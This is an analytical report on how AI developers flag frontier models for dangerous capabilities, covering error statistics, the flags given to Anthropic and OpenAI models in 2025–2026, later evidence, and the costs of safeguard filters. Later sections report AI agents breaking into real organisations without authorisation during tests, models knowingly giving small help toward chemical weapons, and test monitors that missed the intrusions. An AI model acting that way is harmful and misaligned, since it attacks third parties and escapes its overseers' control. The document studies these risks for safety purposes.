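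The overlap among frontier models may well be smaller. The benchmark studies include both weak and strong models, and differences in general ability push all their scores up or down together. Frontier models are more alike in general ability, so the peculiarities of each test should matter more. Tests of how AI agents behave also have less in common than tests of ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that the main shared component accounts for 48.7 per cent of the variation in scores, and that a stricter statistical check showed no common factor.

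### When more models are dangerous

Now suppose that models improve until 20 of the 40 are dangerous, each still in one domain. With the same five independent tests and the same rule, the developer makes 18.7 correct flags and 8.2 mistaken ones, so precision rises from 20 per cent to about 70. A broad rule whose flags are mostly mistaken today could produce mostly correct ones in a few years, because more of the models would be dangerous. The number of dangerous models missed also rises, from 0.3 to 1.3.

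This improvement assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 10 per cent, which it won't if the tests saturate. In the worst case, the developer flags all 40 models and precision is 50 per cent, the base rate. Flagging every model always gives a precision equal to the base rate, so the base rate is a useful comparison. When only 10 per cent of models are dangerous, a precision of 20 per cent is low but still twice what the developer would get by flagging every model.

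The base rate also rises if a developer lowers a capability threshold, because more models then count as dangerous. This can raise precision even if testing hasn't improved, so comparing the precision of two companies with different thresholds would be misleading.

### A second test for flagged models

A developer can keep broad criteria and still remove most of the mistaken flags by testing the flagged models again. Suppose the developer has a slower, more expensive test with 95 per cent sensitivity and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, and uses it only on the 18 or 19 models that the five domain tests flag. About 3.6 correct flags and 1.5 mistaken ones remain, so precision is about 71 per cent. The single broad test produced as many correct flags but more than twice as many mistaken ones.

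Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using a training-compute threshold as the first stage of such a process, followed by evaluations.

The second test can't catch a dangerous model that the first round missed, and it wrongly clears about 0.2 of the dangerous models that the first round caught. It also removes fewer mistaken flags if it tends to repeat the first tests' mistakes. If each harmless model that the first tests wrongly flagged has a 50 per cent chance of being flagged again, 7.4 mistaken flags remain.

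Raising the cut-offs is cheaper but misses more dangerous models. To bring the combined false-alarm rate of five independent tests back to 10 per cent, the developer would have to cut each test's rate to 2.1 per cent, because 0.979⁵ is about 0.9. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, that change lowers each test's sensitivity from 90 per cent to about 70 per cent. The developer would wrongly flag 3.6 models, correctly flag 2.9, and miss 1.1 of the 4 dangerous models instead of 0.3.

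### The cost rule

Whether such a trade is worth making depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C_mistake the cost of flagging a harmless model and C_miss the cost of failing to flag a dangerous one. If the developer flags the model, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_mistake. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_mistake, which is the same as:

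p > C_mistake ÷ (C_mistake + C_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) takes this rule from earlier work by Elkan. If the two errors are equally harmful, the developer should flag a model when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a mistaken flag, the cut-off is a 1 per cent chance of danger. The developer should then flag a model with a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, even though that flag has a 98 per cent chance of being mistaken.

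The rule can also justify flagging less often. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) treats flagging a good edit as a worse error than missing vandalism. If it is 30 times as bad, a program should flag an edit only when it is about 97 per cent sure the edit is vandalism. The paper also gives the example of a bank that reasonably refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

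For AI models, C_miss should include only the harm that a flag would have prevented. If safeguards would stop half the harm from a dangerous model, C_miss is half the total harm, and the developer should require a higher probability of danger before flagging a model.

Changing how heavily each kind of error is weighted can reverse the ranking of testing schemes. The following table gives the expected loss from errors for the original 40 models, 4 of which are dangerous. Losses are measured in units of one mistaken flag and exclude the cost of testing.

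| Scheme | Mistaken flags | Missed models | Cost if a miss is 10 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad test | 3.6 | 0.40 | 7.6 | 43.2 |
| Five domain tests | 14.7 | 0.26 | 17.4 | 40.7 |
| Five tests, then a second test | 1.5 | 0.45 | 6.0 | 46.0 |
| Flag all 40 models | 36 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The two-stage scheme does the least total harm of the four if a miss is 10 times as bad as a mistaken flag, and the most if it is 99 times as bad. At 99 to 1, flagging every model does the least harm, because the tests are too weak to justify clearing any. Of the 32.8 models that the single broad test clears, 0.4 are dangerous. A cleared model therefore has a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous, above the 1 per cent cut-off.

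Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, one without harmful output, can change the odds that a model is unsafe. One of Kaur's examples has the same error rates as the broad test. The procedure draws harmful output from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, so one clean result divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. In the 40-model example, the odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 81, just short of the 1 to 99 that the cost rule requires. If the procedure drew harmful output from safe models as often as from unsafe ones, a clean result would be no evidence at all.

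Most benchmarks shift the odds much less when the harm is rare. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts where an unsafe model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model does so once in 2,000. A clean result lowers the odds of danger by only 23 per cent. It would take about 4,400 such prompts to match a single clean result from the better procedure.

### Why many mistaken flags can be the right number

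If developers follow the cost rule and a miss is much worse than a mistaken flag, most of their flags can be mistaken. In the example, flagging all 40 models produces 36 mistaken flags, but if a miss is 99 times as bad as a mistaken flag, every other scheme in the table does worse. To show that a threshold is too low, a critic needs to argue that the developer overestimated either how bad a miss is or how likely the flagged models were to be dangerous.

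Precision is also an average over all flags, while the dispute is usually about the least certain ones. Adding a few obviously dangerous models to the list would raise precision without making the borderline flags more sensible. A better check would be to look only at models judged to have about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, and see whether about one in a hundred was. But even if that estimate is right, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 100 such models is dangerous. Developers release far too few frontier models for this check to be conclusive soon.

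People also disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that some stakeholders are more willing than others to tolerate unnecessary scrutiny, and some are more willing to tolerate dangerous systems escaping it. Suppose a company thinks missing a dangerous model is 9 times as bad as flagging a safe one, and a government thinks it is 99 times as bad. The company should flag models with more than a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the government those with more than a 1 per cent chance. They will disagree about a model with a 5 per cent chance even if they accept all the same test results.

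### How soon tests detect a dangerous model

The examples so far treat each model as either dangerous or harmless. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model danger as a level that rises as AI improves, and ask how soon tests would reveal that the level had passed a threshold.

They assume that testers can place all dangers on one scale, from mild to severe, and that each part of the scale has a detection rate, which reflects how well the tests cover it. The developer's estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. If the detection rate is r and the true level of danger is d above the threshold, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing is:

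1 − e^(−r × d)

This is the continuous counterpart of 1 − (1 − a)^k. Each added test is another chance of a positive result, which here is a correct detection rather than a false alarm.

In the main illustration, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one point per period. The reported figures imply detection rates of about 2 for a strong set of tests and 0.5 for a weak one. The strong tests take half a period on average to reveal that danger has crossed the threshold, and the weak tests take one and a half. The weak tests have just under a 10 per cent chance of never revealing it.

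The results get much worse when testing is sparser at higher levels of danger. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built tests for more severe dangers, the weak tests have a 40 per cent chance of missing the crossing altogether and the strong tests about 10 per cent. If the threshold itself is above level 6, both miss the crossing more than 80 per cent of the time.

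A developer that puts all its testing effort above the threshold can't see danger approaching and may have no safeguards ready. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests of more severe dangers. They also warn against starting late, because the developer then has less time to build the tests and knows less about how fast danger is rising.

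Bova and colleagues' model can't show whether criteria are too wide, because it leaves out false alarms. It assumes that a test never comes back positive for a level of danger the AI system hasn't reached, so every flag is correct and adding tests can only help. They made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, and they accept that false positives are plausible in practice. The model also puts danger on a single scale, although an AI system can be dangerous in biology and harmless in hacking. They didn't fit the model to real evaluations because they couldn't get the detection rates it needs from published results.

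False alarms could lead to missed risks, because staff working to a tight deadline may dismiss the first real warnings as false positives and then look for reasons to justify having done so. If the developer with the single broad test wrongly dismissed a third of its correct flags, it would act on only 2.4 of the 4 dangerous models, reducing the test's effective sensitivity to 60 per cent.

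## Which models have been flagged, and has later evidence supported the flags?

Anthropic and OpenAI flagged at least twelve models between May 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the only one whose developer concluded that it had reached the threshold. Later evidence mostly supports the flags for hacking, at least as precautions. The evidence on biology is inconclusive, and nine months after flagging Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still could not say whether the model needed its safeguards.

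### Twelve flags

The table covers the best-documented flags and leaves out some releases that inherited an earlier model's safeguards. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for the safeguards it introduced with Opus 4. CB-1 is its later threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 is the one for help with novel ones.

| Model | Date | Level | Stated basis | Safeguards | Lifted? |
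|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 | Anthropic could not rule out the need | Biology filters, security for the weights | No finding either way by Feb 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent | Jul 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | Precaution without definitive evidence | Biology filters and monitoring | None announced |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | ASL-3 | Comparison with Opus 4 | As for Opus 4 | Still in place Feb 2026 |
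| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | ASL-3 | "Demonstrated capabilities" | As for Opus 4 | Still in place Feb 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | High, cyber | OpenAI could not rule it out | Monitoring, vetted access for advanced uses | None announced |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | ASL-3 | Comparison with Opus 4 | As for Opus 4 | None announced |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | ASL-3 | Comparison with Opus 4 | As for Opus 4 | None announced |
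| Claude Mythos 5 | Jun 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic "treats" it as CB-1 | CB-1 safeguards | None announced |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | Critical, cyber | OpenAI found that it met the threshold | Few testers get its full hacking ability | None announced |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic treats it as CB-1 | ASL-3, plus limits on some biology research | None announced |
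| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Sep 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic treats it as CB-1 | As for Claude Opus 5 | None announced |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Oct 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic treats it as CB-1, from automated tests | As for Claude Opus 5 | None announced |

Seven of the twelve flags are clearly precautionary. Anthropic said so about Opus 4, and OpenAI said so about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The other four are the later ASL-3 models. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that models with ASL-3 protections "potentially do meet" the threshold, but that it is highly uncertain. The firmer-sounding phrase "demonstrated capabilities" in the Opus 4.5 system card describes the model's test results and is not a finding that it could help a novice build a weapon.

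The four CB-1 flags are harder to classify. Anthropic (2026) says in its online model summaries that it treats Sonnet 5.5 as a model that could greatly help people with only basic technical training make known weapons. A company that treats a model as dangerous commits itself to safeguards without claiming that anyone has shown the danger. If these four flags also count as precautionary, the total is eleven out of twelve.

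These twelve judgments are not independent, because since launching Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 safeguards for any model with similar or greater general capabilities. It compares those capabilities using automated tests. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5, a small model, for CB-1 with four automated tests and no human participants. Haiku 5.5 scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 or better, and got the same safeguards.

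Opus 4's stronger successors almost certainly have the dangerous capability if Opus 4 had it. If Opus 4 lacked it, its flag was mistaken, but some later flags could still be correct because the models kept improving. A rule based on general capability could also flag a model that was better than Opus 4 at coding but worse at biology.

### Models that developers cleared

Developers tested other models and decided against flagging them, or stopped at a warning.

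| Model | Date | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | Cleared | Far enough below the weapons threshold |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Cleared | Modest gains that did not approach the threshold |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 2025 | Cleared | Necessary abilities present, but not sufficient ones |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Early warning, cyber | Above the alert line, below the threshold |
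| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Aug 2025 | Early warning, CBRN | Close enough to the threshold to trigger an alert |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | Cleared | Less capable than the ASL-3 models |

Google DeepMind sets an alert line below each threshold as a safety buffer. A model that crosses this line triggers an early warning and preparations such as more frequent testing and earlier work on safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the company had to treat a model as above the threshold if it could not argue that the model was below it. The companies' numbers of flags therefore differ partly because they handle models close to a threshold differently.

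No later evidence shows that any of the biology clearances was wrong. This is weak reassurance, because researchers seldom retest old models.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it found the model far enough below the threshold but saw some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It then decided to flag its next most advanced model and give it stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they might be required, and it expected to need practice in running them.

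The test results made Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with new safeguards easier to defend. Some outside experts who tested the model said it behaved qualitatively differently from any other they had tested. Anthropic released the smaller Sonnet 4 at the same time without the new safeguards.

The decision was close, as one trial shows. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent. According to Anthropic, those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. The ASL-3 threshold was 2.8 times, or 70 per cent.

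Opus 4 therefore scored below the 70 per cent line. But the reported margin of error is 13 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 50 to 76 per cent, and Anthropic could not rule out the danger. It could for Sonnet 4, because participants using that model scored 42 per cent with a margin of 11 points, which puts the top of the range at only 53 per cent.

The trial also gave reasons to doubt that Opus 4 was dangerous. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. The experts who probed the model thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they found errors that would stop many attackers.

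Anthropic had kept the option of removing or adjusting the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. By February 2026 it had not established whether the model was above or below the threshold, and it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It gave three reasons: it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much the work depends on hands-on skill, and its tests use substitutes for the real tasks.

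Anthropic had also stopped collecting some of the evidence that could settle the question. It now runs its expensive uplift trials only on models below the frontier, where the results could affect which safeguards a model gets. When it assessed Opus 4.6, it reused the planning result from Opus 4. This saves money, and the stronger model was going to be flagged anyway. But it also makes a precautionary flag on a leading model very unlikely to be lifted, because nobody is running the trial that could justify lifting it. Opus 4 also had stronger successors by then, so clearing it would have eased restrictions for few users.

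*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article by The Next Web, reports that the filters did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its second Risk Report, in August 2026. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company then retroactively worsened its risk rating for known weapons. Even a complete absence of harm during the gap would be little evidence of what an attacker could have done with the flagged models unfiltered, because paid contractors are among the people least likely to be building a weapon.

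### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the most direct test of the biology flags so far, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants worked on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The models were of the same generation as Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so the trial is most relevant to the flags on those two models.

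Four of the 77 participants in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is too small to show whether AI helped novices, hindered them or made no difference. Even if the models had truly doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

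Hong and colleagues also analysed each task separately, which uses more of the data because many people completed some tasks but not the whole sequence. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered a novice's chance of success or more than doubled it.

The thresholds use the word "significant" to describe help but don't define it numerically. If it means doubling a novice's chance of success at a task, an estimate of 1.4 times is about as far from no effect as from a doubling, because 1.4 × 1.4 is roughly 2. The trial should therefore leave someone who was undecided between those two possibilities still undecided.

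Modest help with each task could also add up over a long project. In a made-up example, a project has three stages, and a novice has a 40 per cent chance of completing each one:

| Effect of AI on each stage | Chance of completing a stage | Chance of completing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times as likely | 30% | 3% |
| No effect | 40% | 6% |
| 1.4 times as likely | 56% | 18% |
| Twice as likely | 80% | 51% |

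All four rows are compatible with the trial's estimate for a typical task. The completion rates show no sign that the help accumulated in this way, but with only nine completions in total, such an effect could easily have gone undetected.

The top of the interval, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic used as its line for Opus 4, but this doesn't show that the model was safe. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 2.8 refers to scores for a written plan and the 2.62 to success at physical tasks. A model could triple the quality of a novice's plan and barely change what the novice manages to do in the lab.

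The trial also differs from the scenario behind the flags. Anthropic expects a real attempt to take months, and the attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, which the volunteers did not have to do. The result does not settle whether the models crossed the threshold, but it counts against the more alarming readings of the benchmark scores, since novices with models that beat expert virologists on a written test still mostly failed in the laboratory.

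### Newer models

No comparable laboratory trial with novices and a 2026 model appears to have been published. Anthropic, which supported an extensive laboratory trial, calls the results ambiguous and says more powerful models are out by the time such studies finish. This delay is likely to persist. Developers can use a trial to check whether an old flag was right, but the results will usually come too late for the decision about the newest model.

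Developers have continued to run quicker exercises. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, includes two biology uplift trials, one on writing a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. Both test written work, so they can show whether a model's advice is improving, but they don't resolve the main doubt about Opus 4, which is whether novices can carry out the advice.

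Anthropic's language has become firmer, however. In June 2026, it said it thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is a stronger claim than saying it cannot rule out that capability. The claim concerns skilled groups, who know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so it doesn't prove that a novice would benefit. Still, it makes the CB-1 flag on Mythos 5 easier to defend than the flag on Opus 4 was.

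### Clearances at the higher weapons level

Anthropic says Mythos 5 does not reach CB-2, the higher threshold, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Two weeks before the release, it rewrote CB-2 to focus on replacing scarce experts. The earlier wording covered significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to that wording, though it does not say how destructive the resulting weapons would be. Mythos 5 may therefore be the first model for which the rewrite changed the outcome.

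The evidence for earlier clearances at this level was stronger. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied partly on a trial in which scientists with doctorates tried to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic would rule out the danger if the protocols averaged at least 1.8 critical failures, and they averaged 5.6. Experts who worked with the model for two days found it useful for summarising research and generating many ideas quickly, but they also found that it invented citations, was overconfident and struggled to tell valuable ideas from implausible ones.

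Other results for Opus 4.6 gave more reason for concern. As a proxy for designing new weapons, the model was tested on questions about engineering harmless organisms. It scored 0.60, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. It also exceeded the lower of two warning thresholds on all six computational biology tasks and the upper threshold on three. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most for a novel weapon, so it is hard to say how much weight either set of results deserves.

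Anthropic clears many models at this level by comparing them with other models, just as it flags models at the lower level. It concluded that Sonnet 5.5 does not reach CB-2 because Opus 5.5 doesn't and Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 likewise argues that the model doesn't advance beyond the company's most capable one. This reasoning is sound as long as the first clearance was right. If it was wrong, every clearance based on it may be wrong too.

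### Hacking

OpenAI's two main cyber flags rest on different kinds of evidence. It classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. On 7 August, it similarly could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it replaced that doubt with a finding 25 days later. It then restricted access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

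The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides an outside check. It has built a simulated company network, called a range, in which an AI agent has to get from a first foothold to full control in 32 steps. To finish, a model has to find its way around, use what it learns at one step in the next and recover from mistakes, rather than just answer isolated questions. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

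No model had been reported to finish the range when OpenAI flagged GPT-5.3-Codex, so the range doesn't directly support that flag. It doesn't refute the flag either, because a model can reach OpenAI's High level by removing a bottleneck that limits how many attacks criminals can carry out, and it might do that without completing a whole attack alone. The range does show that the flag was not years too early, since within about two months a competitor's model could complete the kind of attack that OpenAI was worried about.

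The institute's simulated network is also easier to attack than a real one with good security, because it has no defenders who notice an intrusion and respond, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. Completing the simulated attack is good evidence that a model can take over a weakly defended network. OpenAI's Critical level concerns well-defended systems, so Mythos Preview's success does not show that it would have reached that level.

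Mythos Preview never got a cyber flag, because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic still held back a general release and gave the model to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences. A list of flags would omit this decision, even though the decision restricted access more than most of the flags in the table did. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have no cyber flag for the same reason, although Anthropic describes them as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it has released.

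### Intrusions by AI agents

Until July 2026, the evidence came only from simulations. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without authorisation during a test. A review of Anthropic's own tests then found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, also without authorisation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model.

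These intrusions are strong evidence that models of this generation can break into some real systems, which supports treating hacking as a present danger. But breaking into a poorly protected server takes far less skill than breaking into a well-defended one, and the thresholds are about defended targets. The Hugging Face case is the stronger evidence that models can breach defended targets, if the expert Fortune quoted was right that a model combined several previously unknown flaws.

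The intrusions also involved behavior that the cyber flags were not designed to measure. Capability thresholds are based on what a model could do for someone who wanted to attack. These agents attacked systems that they had not been told to attack, which depends on how models behave as well as what they can do. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the tests concerned, and that three of these led to real intrusions, or about one in 47,000. This low rate is weak evidence about the models' skill, because in most of those runs a model may have had no reason to attack anything outside the test.

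The intrusions suggest that Anthropic missed the risk of its models being dangerous hackers, but not that it failed to follow its own thresholds. Mythos 5 already had a flag, but for chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards for that flag filter questions about weapons and protect the model's weights from theft. They were never meant to stop an agent from breaking into someone else's computer.

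### Automated AI research and the sabotage reports

Anthropic handled its threshold for automated AI research differently from all of these. The lower level, which it dropped in February 2026, covered models that could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models that scored below certain levels, but its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model had roughly reached those levels. The company therefore asked 18 employees who used the model heavily whether it could replace such a researcher, and none thought it could. They expected it to struggle to stay on course for several weeks, judge situations and work with colleagues.

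Three months later, Anthropic relied even more on opinion to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of the February Risk Report, says that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, so the company's judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Heavy users probably learn more about a model's weaknesses than any benchmark can show. But the staff surveyed were few, they work for the company whose model they were judging, and they could only report on the tasks they had given it.

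Anthropic responded by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Such a report argues that the risk from a model pursuing goals of its own is acceptably low, which Anthropic's policy required for models that crossed the threshold. Anthropic explained that it could then comply with the policy without making difficult calls about borderline cases. It published the first report under this promise, for Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026.

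Under this approach, Anthropic carries out one of the duties a flag would trigger, writing a report, without flagging the model. This can't produce a mistaken flag, since nobody claims that the model has the capability, and a model that has crossed the threshold unnoticed still gets the scrutiny. The approach works here because Anthropic could write a report for every leading model without restricting any user.

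The promise narrowly excluded Opus 4.5. Anthropic had written a sabotage report for Opus 4, but for Opus 4.5 it did only a preliminary check and said it could make at least as strong an argument if it had to. thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that a report would have been preferable, and worries about a habit of accepting that a developer could show something instead of having the developer show it.

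This approach works only if the reports are good, and later events have tested them. In the corresponding part of its February Risk Report, Anthropic examines eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as tampering with safety experiments or planting weaknesses in code. For each, it considers how often the model would have to misbehave, how hard that would be and what would stop it. It rates monitoring as moderately strong protection against several of them. The separate sabotage report for Opus 4.6 also found unwelcome behaviour. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests involving computer use.

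The intrusions weakened the case for relying on monitoring. As thezvi points out, Anthropic did not notice that its models had broken into real systems until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests. Anthropic monitors test runs with a different system from the one it uses for models that staff use for research, so the failure doesn't show that the second system is equally weak. The failure still led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. A flag would not have caught the problem earlier, because no threshold for research ability measures how well tests are monitored.

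The later evidence on research ability itself is mixed. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 was well below the level of its human engineers, and said that METR's testing was consistent with this. thezvi reports that in a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 and a newer model that Anthropic uses only internally scored 62.8. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in its August Risk Report, but the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says it did so with noticeably less conviction, since its best tests of this kind had saturated.

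Anthropic has since done something similar in biology. It says Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2, yet it gives the model broader safeguards than other CB-1 models, including limits on biology research that could be used for good or harm. In his comments on the August report, thezvi had predicted that a leading developer would act as if a model had crossed a threshold when the model was obviously risky in the way the rule was meant to capture. He also expected developers to find a way around a threshold when a model crossed it but seemed harmless. If he is right on both counts, the official flags will become a less reliable record of which models developers consider dangerous.

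## What does a flag cost developers and users?

Most users of a flagged model lose very little, and the newest published filters require only about 1 per cent more computing. Biologists and security researchers lose the most, because their ordinary work looks like the misuse that developers want to stop. Developers publish figures for only part of the burden, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the total.

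| Cost | Who bears it | What developers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Developer | The number of controls, but no budget |
| Computing for filters | Developer | Measured percentages |
| Staff time | Developer | One relative figure, no headcount |
| Delayed or restricted release | Both | Dates, but not lost sales or lost work |
| Blocked harmless requests | Mostly users | Overall refusal rates, rarely split into right and wrong refusals |

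### Security, staff and delay

The hundred or more security controls that came with the Opus 4 flag include a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 20 gigabytes a day. A thief who had already broken in would need 100 days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic says that setting up these limits also made it better at detecting intruders, because it had to work out how data moves through its systems.

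Much of this work is a one-time expense that also protects later models. A company would want some of it even without a flag, because its model weights are among the most valuable things it owns.

Staff time is harder to judge. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It did not disclose how many people it moved or what work they left undone.

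A flag can also narrow a release. When OpenAI flagged GPT-5.3-Codex, it released the model to paying ChatGPT users but held back full access through its API, which developers use to build a model into their own software and run it at scale. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits for work on cyber defence. This is one of the few costs with a published figure, though the credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value. OpenAI probably lost more in sales by holding back the API, but it has given no figure for those losses.

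### How a request filter works

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They had a language model write thousands of examples of each kind, disguised some of them in the ways attackers do, and trained two classifiers on the results.

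One classifier reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token (a word or part of a word), estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate rises above a cut-off, the system stops the answer. It can't undo a stop, so every extra token in a long harmless answer is another chance for a false alarm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced this problem by averaging the estimates over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word is less likely to end a harmless answer.

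Lowering the cut-off stops more dangerous requests and more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives ten million harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones a day. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Cut-off score | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Error rate on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
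| 0.5 | 95 | 100,000 | 1% |

At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the filter blocks 10,000 harmless requests a day, and more than 99 per cent of everything it blocks is harmless. For each additional dangerous request blocked, lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 blocks 360 more harmless ones, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 blocks 9,000 more. By the cost rule, that last step makes sense only if missing a dangerous request is more than 9,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

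Sharma and colleagues first set limits on mistakes, then chose the cut-offs that stopped the most attacks within those limits. One limit was that the filters could raise the share of mistaken refusals by at most half a percentage point in long conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### From 44 per cent to 0.05

Anthropic's prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it unusable as a product. It refused so much because Sharma and colleagues had built it to withstand a contest in which about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past it. None of them got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. An improved version with similar rules refused about 1.74 per cent.

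The figure usually quoted, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate, comes from another version of the filters, which covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested that version on 5,000 real conversations, so the rise amounts to about 19 more refusals. Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant. The filters stopped 95 per cent of a set of simulated attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the model's own training. They also added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to answer users.

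Cunningham and colleagues reduce the compute needed by checking exchanges in two stages. First, a probe reads the model's internal activity as it writes, which takes very little extra compute because the model produces that activity anyway. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of the traffic in their test, go on to a separate classifier. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, they ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, scoring real requests without acting on them. The system would have refused 0.05 per cent of those requests.

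| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production requests refused | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers, cheap one first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
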